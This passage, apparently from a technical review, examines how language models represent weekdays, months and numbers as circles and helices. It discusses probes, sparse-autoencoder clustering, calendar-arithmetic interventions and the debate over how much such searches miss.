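None of these scores could have revealed a circle. Suppose a model places the twelve months perfectly around a circle, and a researcher who doesn't suspect this fits a linear probe to the month number, from January = 0 to December = 11. The best possible probe for month $k$ is

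$$\hat y_k=5.5-\cos(30^\circ k)-3.73\,\sin(30^\circ k),$$

and it makes these predictions:

| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Prediction | 4.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 8.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 8.2 | 6.5 |

The squared errors add up to 53.4, and the squared distances of the true numbers from their average add up to 143, so

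$$R^2=1-\frac{53.4}{143}\approx 0.63.$$

For $n$ items around a circle, the general formula is $6/\big((n^2-1)\sin^2(\pi/n)\big)$. This gives 0.66 for the days of the week and approaches 0.61 as $n$ grows.

A score of 0.63 would have been unremarkable in either study, since it is higher than the 7B model's score for headlines and only slightly below word2vec's for latitude. A researcher who saw it would reasonably conclude that the model represents the order of the months, with a little noise. The errors are much more informative than the score. The probe gives January and June the same number, and its two worst predictions are for January and December, where the yearly cycle closes. If the researcher left December out of the fitting, the probe would predict 5 for it, the number for June.

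A much higher score would not rule out a loop either. If the months also followed a second wave that repeated twice a year, they would still form a closed loop, but the linear probe would score 0.79. Adding a third wave that repeated three times a year would raise the score to 0.88.

Comparing linear and nonlinear probes is a better way to check for a loop. If the months lay on a perfect circle, a nonlinear probe could work out the angle and get every month right, so a nonlinear score far above the linear one would suggest a loop. Gurnee and Tegmark found almost no gap for latitude and dates, which suggests that the models did not represent either as a loop. This is expected, since neither quantity repeats.

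Longitude wraps around at the 180-degree line, so Fiji and Samoa, which are close together on opposite sides of it, have longitudes at opposite ends of the scale. The probes predicted longitude as a plain number, so they were trained to keep the two apart. Few places are in that part of the Pacific, so any wrapping would have had little effect on the score. A circular probe would have been the natural way to test for it.

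The probes for latitude and year were good evidence that language models represent ordered quantities, but did not bear on whether they represent periodic ones. Engels and colleagues cite these results as examples of one-dimensional representations.

### Start years in GPT-2

Two 2023 studies of numbers came closer to finding circular representations. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and looked at which two digits it predicted next. On average, GPT-2 gave valid end years a total probability 81.7 percentage points higher than invalid ones.

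A few attention heads copy the start year to the end of the sentence, and the later layers then raise the probability of every larger number. No single neuron makes this comparison, but the ten most important neurons in one layer together approximate it.

The researchers applied PCA to the activations entering these later layers, with one point for each start year from 02 to 98. In the plot of the first two components, the years ran clockwise in order. The embeddings of the year tokens already had a similar structure, except that 02 to 09 sat apart from the rest. Engels and colleagues describe the shape as a U. An open curve suits the task better than a circle, because placing 98 next to 02 would not help the model compute that 98 is greater. The curve could also be a side effect of applying PCA to a smooth sequence.

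Hanna and colleagues could not show that GPT-2 used the curve. Removing the dimensions that PCA had found made little difference to its answers. They also used a stronger method to remove everything about the year that a linear probe could read from the attention heads' output. GPT-2 could still do most of the task, though the margin fell from 81.7 to 64.7 points.

### Numbers that share a last digit

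In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found a repeating pattern while studying attention heads that turn an item in a series into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "two" into "three". They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models, and examined one in Pythia-1.4B in detail.

They did use a sparse autoencoder, with 512 latents, which they trained on the output of the first layer's neurons for the numbers 0 to 500 and for words such as days and months. For each number, they then identified the latent that mattered most to the head's prediction of the next number. Numbers with the same last digit, such as 3, 13 and 23, often shared that latent. They averaged over 100 training runs to obtain ten directions, one for each last digit. The finding dates from December 2023, several months before Engels and colleagues clustered latents.

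Gould and colleagues also checked the result without the autoencoder. They fitted a linear probe to predict a number's last digit, and its ten directions were similar to the autoencoder's ten, with an average cosine similarity of 0.71. They trained the probe only on numerals, but it gave the right last digit for 94 of 102 other tokens, including "February" and "twelve". Many of the neurons that mattered most to the head also fired in a pattern that repeated every ten numbers.

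The researchers could then change a word's place in its series. They took the vector for "fifth", subtracted the direction for 5 and added the one for 7, and the head produced "eighth". When the new digit was higher, this worked in 89 per cent of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53 per cent for months. It failed for days of the week.

These ten directions repeat along the number line, but that does not make them a circle. If they were all equally far apart, they would track the last digit just as well. The published analysis does not report how the ten are arranged relative to one another. (Later work fitted waves of several periods to the number vectors of pretrained models, which is a more direct test.)

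The direction for 1 also made the head treat a month as November, the eleventh month, rather than January. This suggests that the model numbers the months in base ten instead of using the calendar's cycle of twelve. This fits what Feucht and colleagues later found in Llama-3.1-8B.

Gould and colleagues also looked for calendar cycles, using probes for remainders after division by other numbers. The probe for remainders after division by 7 got none of the seven days right, and the one for 12 got eight of the twelve months. These results don't rule out circles of weekdays and months, because the probes were also trained on numerals and could succeed only if weekdays used the same directions as the numbers 0 to 500. They would have missed a circle for the weekdays alone in its own plane.

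The autoencoder could have missed such a circle as well. Numerals dominated its training data, and the researchers set out to interpret only the latents it learned for numerals. They also examined these latents one at a time, and no single latent can show a circle.

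## The 2024 search: circles from clustered sparse-autoencoder latents

Because no single latent can show a circle, Engels and colleagues grouped the latents and plotted what each group represents together. They found ordered loops of weekdays and months in both GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. They also claimed that language models use these circles to calculate and, more tentatively, that the weekday circle represents continuous time. Other researchers tested both claims in 2026, and their results did not fully support either.

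### Why a circle should take many latents

The method relies on the prediction that a sparse autoencoder with a large dictionary will represent a circle with many latents spread around it. For example, the seven days of the week could be evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). Latent strengths can't be negative, so rebuilding the days from horizontal and vertical directions takes four latents, pointing right, left, up and down. Tuesday, at (0.62, 0.78), would then need two active latents, as would every other day except Monday. With a separate latent for each day, each day needs only one. Training penalises active latents, so it should favour separate latents if the dictionary has room for them.

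Latents for neighbouring days then point in similar directions. On this ideal circle, their cosine similarity is 0.62, while for days three steps apart it is −0.90. Monday's latent points nearly opposite to Thursday's, but a chain of similar neighbours connects them, so a clustering method that follows such chains will put all seven latents in one group.

Engels and colleagues checked the prediction on artificial data. A sparse autoencoder with two latents, trained on points from a single circle, had to use both for every point. With ten, the latents spread out around the circle and only some were active for each point. In a second test, each data point lay on one of two circles in a ten-dimensional space. An autoencoder with 64 latents learned vectors that lay almost exactly in the plane of one circle or the other, and clustering separated the two sets perfectly. This test was easy because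 the planes were at right angles and the researchers set the number of clusters to two.

The argument also assumes that the dictionary is large enough and that the circle is active often enough for training to reward reconstructing it. A cycle that rarely appears in the text could produce no cluster.

### From clusters to planes

For GPT-2 small, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with about 25,000 latents that Joseph Bloom had trained on layer 7. They computed the angle between every pair of dictionary vectors, then sorted the latents into 1,000 clusters using spectral clustering, a method for finding groups with high similarity within them and low similarity between them.

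For Mistral 7B they trained their own autoencoders on more than a billion tokens, at layers 8, 16 and 24. Each had 65,536 latents, which made spectral clustering difficult. At layer 8 they instead linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours by cosine similarity and deleted links with a similarity below 0.5. This left about 2,700 connected sets of latents, which they treated as clusters. A threshold that is too low merges all the latents into one cluster and one that is too high isolates every latent, but the weekday cluster appeared over a reasonably stable range in between.

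The next step isolates what a cluster $C$ represents. The researchers ran text through the model and the autoencoder, and rebuilt each activation from that cluster's latents only:

$$\hat{x}_C=\sum_{i\in C} c_i f_i.$$

They dropped every activation on which none of the cluster's latents was active. For a weekday cluster, this removes most of the text, and the remaining activations lose whatever other latents represent, such as topic or grammar. Finally, they applied PCA to the rebuilt activations and looked at the planes of components 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5.

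The filtering is a large practical advantage over ordinary PCA. In a plot of the activations for all the tokens in a text, much larger sources of variation would hide a small circle. Researchers usually avoid this by choosing the seven weekday names in advance, whereas this method uses the cluster to select the tokens.

### Two scores for a plane

A cluster may only group separate features together, so Engels and colleagues wanted to identify features that really need two dimensions, which they call irreducible. They define a feature $f$ as reducible if some rotation splits it into parts $a$ and $b$ such that either the parts are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or the feature is a mixture of simpler features that are never active together, such as breeds of dog. Real features rarely meet either condition exactly, so they score how close a feature comes to each.

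The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations:

$$S(f)=\min I(a;b),\qquad I(a;b)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}\right].$$

Mutual information is zero when knowing $a$ reveals nothing about $b$. It is the average of the PMI that word vectors approximate for pairs of words. On a circle of radius 1, a horizontal coordinate of 1 means the vertical coordinate must be 0, and a similar dependence remains however the circle is rotated. Taking the minimum over rotations is necessary because a cigar-shaped normal distribution lying diagonally also looks dependent, but rotating it to line up with the axes removes the dependence. The researchers tried 1,000 angles and estimated the mutual information on a 40 by 40 grid. A high score means that the feature is hard to separate.

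The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow straight band:

$$M_\epsilon(f)=\max_{v,\,c}\ P\left(|v\cdot f+c|<\epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[(v\cdot f+c)^2\right]}\right).$$

The vector $v$ sets the direction of the band and $c$ its position. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the value Engels and colleagues used, the band extends on each side to a tenth of the points' typical distance from its centre line. *Notes on Geometry Papers*, a set of online reading notes, gives the example of a supposed two-dimensional feature that uses one direction on 60 per cent of tokens and another on the remaining 40. A band along the first direction contains 60 per cent of the points, which shows that the feature is a mixture. A regular heptagon of seven equally common points looks much less like a mixture, because no such band can contain more than two of them, or 29 per cent.

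A promising cluster therefore has a high separability index and a low mixture index. Engels and colleagues averaged each index over the PCA planes and ranked the clusters by $(1-M_\epsilon)\,S$. Most GPT-2 clusters score poorly on both indices. According to *Notes on Geometry Papers*, the separability index is mostly below 0.2 and the mixture index mostly above 0.4.

Neither score measures order, so swapping the labels for Tuesday and Friday would change neither. The scores may not even rule out seven equidistant points, because the researchers scored only planes. On a plane where those points project as a heptagon, the mixture index is 29 per cent again. In their full six-dimensional space it would be 86 per cent, because six of the seven points lie in one flat slice. A high rank is a good reason to look at a cluster, but the evidence for calendar order has to come from the plot.

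### What the clusters contained

In layer 7 of GPT-2, three clusters showed items in order around a loop: the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century. The researchers had picked these clusters out by eye, and they then ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. A second ranking, based on each cluster's separate ranks on the two scores, placed them 8th, 105th and 12th. The weekdays and years therefore rank high either way, while the rank of the months depends heavily on how the scores are combined. The other top clusters in the first ranking include one for the word "such" and one for "B", in which the points also seem to group partly by the next token.

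Unlike weekdays and months, years don't repeat. Engels and colleagues describe the years as arranged in a circle, but nothing in the calendar joins 1999 to 1900, and PCA often bends an open sequence into an arc. They suggest that the weekdays and months are best described as forming a cone rather than a flat ring, because the ring widens along the first component, which tracks how strongly the cluster is active.

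Mistral 7B also had circles of weekdays and months, with weekend tokens between Saturday and Sunday and seasons among the months. "Winter" lay between December and January, which is good evidence that the loop closes at the end of the year. The 2015 maps of calendar words had left this unclear.

Engels and colleagues found no other obviously interesting and clearly irreducible features in Mistral, and they don't know why the search produced so few. They may have failed to recognise some high-scoring features, or most such features may need more than two dimensions. The clustering may be too weak, or there may be very few such features.

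### Calendar arithmetic

To find out whether models use the circles, the researchers gave the models prompts whose answers depend on calendar order, such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". The prompts paired each weekday with every offset from 1 to 7 days, and each month with every offset from 1 to 12 months. The researchers counted the highest-scoring weekday or month as the model's answer.

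| Model | Weekdays correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the arithmetic, so it must have acquired them for some other reason. The two larger models had only trivial accuracy when the same problems were written as explicit modular addition, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

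The two larger models make different kinds of errors. Of Mistral's 18 wrong weekdays, 13 were exactly one day too early, and 17 of its 19 wrong months were one month too early. A circular representation could explain these near misses, since it places neighbouring days and months close together, but so could an ordinary counting error. Llama's 20 wrong weekday answers were all Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday. For example, it answered Tuesday when asked for one day from Thursday. This pattern looks more like a preference for certain words than a failed calculation.

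### Overwriting the circle

Most of the interventions did not use the clustered latents. The researchers fitted their circular probe to the activations from the task itself, at the token that names the day or month, and then overwrote the circular coordinates with those of another day $k'$:

$$x^{*}=\bar{x}+W^{\top}P^{+}\big(\mathrm{circle}(k')-P\,W\bar{x}\big).$$

$\bar{x}$ is the average activation over the prompts, which replaces everything in the activation that is off the circle. $W$ is the PCA reduction, $P$ is the probe, and $P^{+}$, the pseudoinverse of $P$, maps a point on the circle back to the five principal components that the probe uses. Replacing the day in each question with each of the six others gave 294 trials, and doing the same for months gave 1,584.

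The researchers measured the intervention's success by the difference in logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. They subtracted the logit of the answer for the new day from the logit of the original answer, so a more negative difference means a more successful intervention. At a difference of −1, the new answer is about 2.7 times as probable as the original.

In the early layers of both models, overwriting the circle's two coordinates with those for another day worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about that day, especially for weekdays. The effect disappeared after layers 15 to 17, where attention heads copy the day to the final token. Two coordinates can therefore carry nearly all the information about the day that the model needs to answer.

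Overwriting the circle usually also worked better than copying the top five principal components from another run. This comparison is biased towards the circle, because the researchers averaged out the rest of the activation only when they overwrote the circle. When they copied the components, the rest could still contain the original day.

Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to positions that no weekday occupies, at 100 angles and up to two radii from the circle's centre. In layer 5 of Mistral, the angle determined which answer the model favoured, and they concluded that the model uses the angle to identify the day.

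None of these trials shows that calendar order matters, because a circular probe can find a heptagon even in seven equidistant points. Intervening with the days in scrambled order might also change the answers, though probably less strongly. That control would have shown how much of the effect depends on the true order.

### The clustered plane as a test

A separate experiment comes closer to such a control. Engels and colleagues projected the task activations onto the plane of weekdays that they had found by clustering at layer 8 of Mistral. The activations formed a circle there too, even though the clusters came from general text. The researchers then fitted a probe within this plane and repeated the intervention. A linear map from a plane to itself can rotate, stretch or flip seven points on a loop but can't rearrange them, so the probe could not have created the calendar order.

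They applied both probes at layer 8, then at nearby layers without refitting them. The table shows the average logit differences at layers 8 and 6.

| Source of the circle | Layer 8 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| PCA of task activations at layer 8 | −2.58 | 0.029 |
| Clustered latents at layer 8 | −2.01 | −2.32 |

At layer 8, the clustered plane did slightly worse than the probe fitted to the task, but it still made the new answer about seven times as probable as the old one. More surprisingly, at layer 6 the clustered plane made the new answer ten times as probable, while the task probe left the two answers about equally likely, as if the intervention had only erased the original day.

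Engels and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may be finding more "true", or at least more robust, features. This is plausibly because their circular probe could adapt to details of 49 similar prompts at one layer, whereas the autoencoder had to represent weekdays across a billion tokens of varied text. The result covers one task in one model, so it doesn't establish that clustered planes are better in general, but it is the paper's strongest evidence that the model depends on the circle found by clustering.

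### Whether models calculate on the circle

These interventions all concern the day or month in the question. The answer forms later, at the final token, where an ordinary PCA plot showed no obvious circle. Engels and colleagues therefore used a method they call explanation via regression. They predicted the activations from the day and the number in the question, subtracted the predictions, and applied PCA to what was left. At layer 25 of Mistral, the answers then formed a clean circle. They took this as a sign that the model might be using something like the clock or pizza algorithm found in small networks trained on modular addition.

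Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, adds the month and the number in base ing ten and then converts the sum to a month. To locate the addition, Feucht and colleagues searched each layer for a few directions whose values they could copy from one question to another with a predictable effect on the answer. Just before layer 18's neurons, they could swap the month with more than 95 per cent success. Just after those neurons, success fell by about 80 percentage points, and they could swap the answer instead. Weekdays, hours and ordinary addition showed much the same pattern.

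Only 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in layer 18, perform most of this computation. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while keeping them and setting all the others in the layer to zero reduced it only to 86 per cent. The neurons that mattered for weekdays and months were subsets of these 28.

The circles the model uses at this stage represent numbers, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22. The neurons with period 2 indicate an even number, those with period 10 indicate a last digit of 2, and those with period 20 indicate a remainder of 2 when the sum is divided by 20. Together these narrow down the answer, much as several frequencies do in a network trained on modular addition. Two of the neurons track only whether the sum is odd or even. Setting just those two to zero moved probability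 from the right answer to its neighbours.

Two further results make it hard to explain this as rotation around the calendar. First, three months after December and fifteen months after December are both March, but the model represents their sums, 15 and 27, differently at layer 18. Second, Feucht and colleagues changed the model's answers using probes fitted only to ordinary addition. For "four months after March", they changed the sum from 7 to 6, aiming to change the answer from July to June, and this kind of steering worked for months, weekdays and hours.

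The model's mistakes fit the same account. When it wrongly answered a question, such as which month is twenty months after October, transferring the activation to an addition problem produced the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases. The model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the total into a month.

Both papers could be right about the final token, since a model that converts the sum to a day or month in its late layers would be expected to have a circle for the answer at layer 25. But Engels and colleagues called the circles "the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks", and that isn't true of the addition in Llama-3.1-8B, where the circle supplies the month and the model adds using number circles. Nobody has shown whether Mistral works the same way. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, and they didn't examine how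 the sum becomes a month.

### Whether the weekday circle represents continuous time

Engels and colleagues noticed that in most of their plots the days sat at the corners of a heptagon and the months at the corners of a twelve-sided figure, with nothing in between. Intermediate points would make the circle look more like a representation of time than a set of labels in a ring, so they tried phrases such as "very late on Monday". In layer 30 of Mistral, the representations of these phrases shifted slightly towards the neighbouring day. "Morning" and "evening" had a similar effect.

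This was only a plot, but in October 2026 Gupta and colleagues measured the shift in Llama-3.1-8B with 22 clock times on each day. If the angle represented time continuously, the hours of a single day would span about 51 degrees, about 26 on either side of its centre. The largest shift was 6.3 degrees. This result agrees with those from the weather phrases and the steering towards other hours, which also showed that the model represents the time of day almost entirely off the circle.

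They then asked whether positions between two days could represent something else, such as uncertainty about which day it is. They wrote sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how strongly each favoured one day. For days two or three steps apart, the activations stayed near the direction of one day or the other. As the two days became equally likely, the activations moved towards the centre by 21 to 27 per cent, rather than around the ring. Gupta and colleagues compare these directions to spokes. For neighbouring days, where a continuous ring would be most plausible, the two groups were too close together to separate cleanly.

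Ordinary web text did not fill the gaps between days either. The researchers collected 49,678 excerpts ending in the name of a day, and the activations for each day were widely scattered. They then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius, leaving seven distinct clusters. The context had mostly shifted the whole ring and had little effect on a day's position around it. But this test included only the names of days, so it couldn't detect words like "weekend", which Engels and colleagues had found between Saturday and Sunday in Mistral.

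### Smooth steering late, steps early

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), by Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, provides the best evidence for a continuous circle. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer-28 activations of all questions with the same answer. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They then moved the activation from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line, and recorded how the model's probabilities for the seven days changed.

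Along the curve, the probability passed smoothly from each day to the next. On the straight line, it tended to jump between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle the model sometimes favoured unrelated words. To measure this, the researchers fitted a second curve through the model's normal output probabilities, with no intervention, and calculated how far each path strayed from it. The distance between two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$ was

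$$d(p,q)=-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_i\,q_i},$$

which is zero when they are identical. Added up over the path, the distance was 0.34 for the curve and 0.93 for the straight line. For months it was 0.36 and 1.09.

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a smooth sequence of output probabilities and searched for activations that would produce it. The activations they found followed the curve better than a straight line did. For weekdays, the $R^2$ was 0.77 against 0.42. They concluded that the shapes of the representation and the behaviour reflect a common structure.

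The first comparison partly favours the curve by design. Unlike a straight line, a curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, where the model would give normal answers even if the space between the days had no meaning. Only the behaviour between neighbouring averages can show whether the circle is continuous, and the smooth transitions there support continuity.

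Gupta and colleagues traced much of the smoothness to the choice of layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so few remain after layer 28, and a blend of two answers there turns fairly directly into a blend of two probabilities. When they moved the day in the question along a similar curve at layer 2, the output changed in steps, barely moving near each day and changing quickly between days. The same happened with the questions Wurgaft and colleagues had used. The later layers apparently pull an in-between position towards one of the seven days.

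The circle represents the day in the question at layer 2 and the answer at layer 28, so the two experiments also steer different things. On these questions, steering the day in the question worked about 70 per cent of the time up to layer 14 and not at all by layer 22. Steering the answer failed until layer 18 and worked 83 per cent of the time by layer 31. These layers closely match those where Engels and colleagues saw the day copied and Feucht and colleagues saw the sum appear. Smooth steering at layer 28 is therefore good evidence about how the model expresses an answer but weak evidence about how it represents a day.

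Gupta and colleagues offer one more argument for discrete states, based on sensitivity. Earlier studies had found that small changes to activations produced by real text often have little effect. They therefore changed the layer-2 activation slightly at many points on and around the ring and measured how much layer 28 changed. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven days. For movements along the ring, it was 3.7 times as high between the days as at them in Llama, 6.7 times in Mistral 7B and 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. Averaged over all directions, though, the difference was only 12 per cent in Llama and almost zero in GPT-2 XL.

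The researchers caution that nobody yet knows what causes these stable regions or whether they reliably mark the activations that real text produces. The results on uncertainty and web text don't depend on the answers and are more convincing.

Weekdays are also an easy case for finding separate states, because there are only seven and each has its own name. A continuous quantity, such as colour, would be a fairer test of whether a ring in a language model can represent the values in between. Gupta and colleagues leave that test to later work.

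## How much the clustering depended on what was already known

Engels and colleagues knew before they started that networks can form circles, although they did not give their method a list of weekday names. Two of the five authors, Eric Michaud and Max Tegmark, had worked on the 2022 paper by Liu and colleagues that found a circle in a transformer trained on modular addition. They tested the clustering on artificial circles modelled on results of that kind. In the last step of the method, they looked through plots for "known" structures, and the paper's example is a circle. They may therefore have found circles because they were looking for them.

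### The streetlight argument

Jake Mendel of Apollo Research raised this objection in 2024. He suspected a streetlight effect, in which people search where it is easy to see rather than where there is most to find. A circle is easy to see in a two-dimensional plot, and researchers had already learned to recognise one from Nanda and colleagues' work on modular addition.

Mendel accepted that the circles were real and concluded that much other structure probably goes unseen. He argued that, since dictionary vectors are sometimes arranged meaningfully, it is more natural to assume that they usually are than to treat weekdays and months as rare exceptions.

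He was arguing more broadly against the idea that a list of latents, with a description of each, could fully explain what a layer represents. Suppose someone builds a copy of the layer from such a list. The copy has a latent for each weekday, active on the right text, but the builder has placed the vectors wherever they fit. The copy represents all seven days but not their order, so the list left out information that a network might need.

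He also pointed to UMAP, a method that flattens many vectors into a map while keeping neighbours together as far as possible. He reasoned that if the positions of dictionary vectors meant nothing, the maps should look random, but they contain rich structure. And when researchers train a larger dictionary, one latent often splits into several with related meanings. Both observations show that position and meaning are related, but they are weaker evidence for hidden shapes, because simple grouping by topic would produce them too.

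### Why repeating series form circles anyway

One reply to Mendel is that a circle is the natural form for any series that repeats, so circles would keep turning up however people searched. Suppose that the distance between two weekday vectors depends only on how many steps separate the days in the weekly cycle. Then, however many dimensions the vectors occupy, they are a combination of three circles in separate planes, with frequencies 1, 2 and 3. If the circles have radii $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, the squared distance between days $d$ steps apart is

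$$D(d)^2=\sum_{k=1}^{3}4r_k^2\sin^2\frac{\pi kd}{7}.$$

When all three radii equal $r$, the squared distance between every pair of days is $7r^2$. Seven equidistant points, which have no order, therefore also form three circles of equal size. When $r_1$ is larger than the other two radii, PCA puts the calendar circle first, and someone who had never heard of modular addition would see the same plot.

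This reply answers half of the objection well. The researchers' expectations can't have put the twelve months in order, and any method that recovers the months' main directions of variation will show a ring. But the reply doesn't explain why $r_1$ should be the largest radius. It also applies only to repeating series, so it doesn't show how much structure of other kinds the search missed.

### Two clear circles in 2,000 clusters

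In GPT-2 small, Engels and colleagues inspected plots of about 500 of the 1,000 clusters, starting with those whose latents had the most similar vectors. They marked twelve as possibly interesting. Three represented the weekdays, the months and the years of the century. Five more involved numbers or dates: another set of years, numbers arranged by value, sums of money, words such as "million" and "billion", and the hyphens in number ranges, ordered by the first number. The other four represented pairs of opposites: left and right, up and down, long and short, and Republican and Democrat.

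Only three of the twelve looked like circles, so the researchers noticed other shapes too. Most of the others vary along a single axis, which is even easier to see than a circle. The list therefore fits Mendel's suspicion that people notice the shapes a flat plot displays best.

The share of interesting clusters was even lower in Mistral 7B. The researchers inspected about 2,000 of the roughly 2,700 clusters and found only two that were clearly interesting, the weekdays and the months.

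If meaningful shapes were very common and easy to recognise, such a search should have found more of them. Finding so few is weaker evidence against shapes that are hard to recognise. The researchers mostly coloured the points by the current token, so an arrangement that depended on the rest of the sentence could have looked like noise.

Later work supports one of the explanations given in the 2024 paper, that most such features need more than two dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues note that plots of colours by hue, dates and the years of the twentieth century, some of them from the 2024 search, form a curve like the seam of a baseball when viewed in three dimensions. A flat plot shows only one projection of such a curve, so even some of the structures that the search found were more complicated than they looked.

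They also suggested that the clustering was too weak, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to take this seriously. It distinguishes two ways a sparse autoencoder can represent a curved shape. The autoencoder can use many latents that each cover a small region, or a few that serve as shared axes for the whole shape. The 2024 search relied on the first way, in which neighbouring latents have similar vectors. Shared axes may be at right angles, with a cosine similarity of zero, in which case their similarity gives no basis for grouping them. Bhalla and colleagues find that real autoencoders mix the two in a fragmented form they call dilution.

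*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind that work, groups latents differently, by which ones tend to be active on the same activations. This method found several curved arrangements in Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers write that they were surprised by how rich these were. This supports Mendel's view, but the post shows selected examples and does not report how many clusters they came from, so readers can't tell whether the yield was better than one in a thousand. The 2024 team had also tried grouping latents by joint activity and found nothing interesting, so the improvement could come from the details of the method, the model or the autoencoder.

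### Whether the search needed a dictionary

A researcher who already knows to look at days or months can find the circle without a dictionary. For calendar questions, Engels and colleagues applied ordinary PCA to the activations at the word naming the day or month. The circle appeared in the first two components at many layers, including layer 30 of Mistral for weekdays and layer 5 of Llama 3 8B for months. So for a known list of words, PCA shows the circle at least as clearly as a dictionary does.

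The simpler method requires a researcher to choose the words, though, which the clustering did automatically. The clusters also included words that a researcher might not have listed, such as "weekend" and "winter" in Mistral.

Recognising the result still took outside knowledge. Seven coloured groups of points in a ring look significant only to someone who knows the order of the days of the week. If the series had been unfamiliar, the same plot might have looked like seven unrelated groups.

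The automatic scores reduce this dependence somewhat, because they contain no calendar information and do not test specifically for circles. Someone who went through the top 28 clusters in GPT-2, or the top 105 under the alternative ranking, would have found the weekdays, months and years without seeing any plots beforehand. But nobody has shown that the researchers would have made the discovery from the scores alone.

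PCA shows GPT-2's weekdays in a clear circle when applied to the weekday latents' reconstructions of activations from real text. PCA on the latents' dictionary vectors alone, which requires no text, also puts the days in the right order, but the arrangement is much harder to see. Several of these latents are active on more than one day, at different strengths. The vectors don't include those strengths, and PCA on them gives a rarely active latent as much weight as a common one.

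Together with the plain PCA result, this suggests that the circle was already in the model's activations and that the dictionary mainly isolated it.

### Numbers: a line in the plot and a helix in the fit

A search by eye can miss structure in how models represent numbers. The 2024 team interpreted one GPT-2 cluster as numbers arranged along a line by value. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) started instead from the hypothesis that number representations might be periodic, and found a helix with several circles.

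They ran GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, on the integers from 0 to 360 and took the activations after its first layer. A Fourier transform along the number line showed strong components with periods of 2, 5 and 10. For the numbers 0 to 99, the first principal component was roughly a straight line. They combined the two findings by modelling the activation for a number $a$ as a weighted sum of

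$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100.$$

The representation is a helix with four circles sharing one axis. The period of 100 was partly an assumption. The data had a large component at that period, but the researchers distrusted components with such long periods and included it also because we write numbers in base ten.

To check whether the model uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activation at that number with the fitted helix's value for the right one, and measured how much the right answer's score rose. The table shows the largest rise at any layer, next to the rises for the real activation and for a PCA reconstruction with as many components as the helix has terms.

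| Task | Real activation | PCA | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| $a-23$ | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a\times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Remainder of $a$ after division by 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Solve $x-a=0$ | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

The helix does better than PCA at addition and subtraction, which is strong evidence that the model uses the periodic part. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. PCA does better on three other tasks, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that number representations may contain structure that the helix leaves out. Their hypothesis helped them find the circles but may also have caused them to miss other structure. Feucht and colleagues later found additional circles, with periods of 20 and 50, in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the other models Kantamneni and Tegmark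 had tested.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also argue that the models add with the clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for both numbers to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14, and neurons in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum. At some layers, this nine-term helix reproduced the model's behaviour better than a PCA reconstruction with 27 components. This is good evidence that the model represents the sum as a helix, but weaker evidence that it uses the clock algorithm, since the pizza algorithm in small networks also ends with the sum on a circle.

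The comparison with the 2024 cluster isn't exact. That cluster came from layer 7 of GPT-2 small, and nobody seems to have tested it for these periods. It may well have contained them, since Kantamneni and Tegmark cite a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues that found Fourier components in a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned for addition. In GPT-J, the circles with the shortest periods are the smallest, and the whole structure needs more than the four dimensions that the 2024 team plotted for each cluster. Even if the circles were present, the line by value would be easier to see.

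Unlike clustering, a Fourier transform requires the items to be put in order first. Kantamneni and Tegmark could detect small circles because they supplied the order of the numbers themselves.

### Character counts: a case where guessing failed

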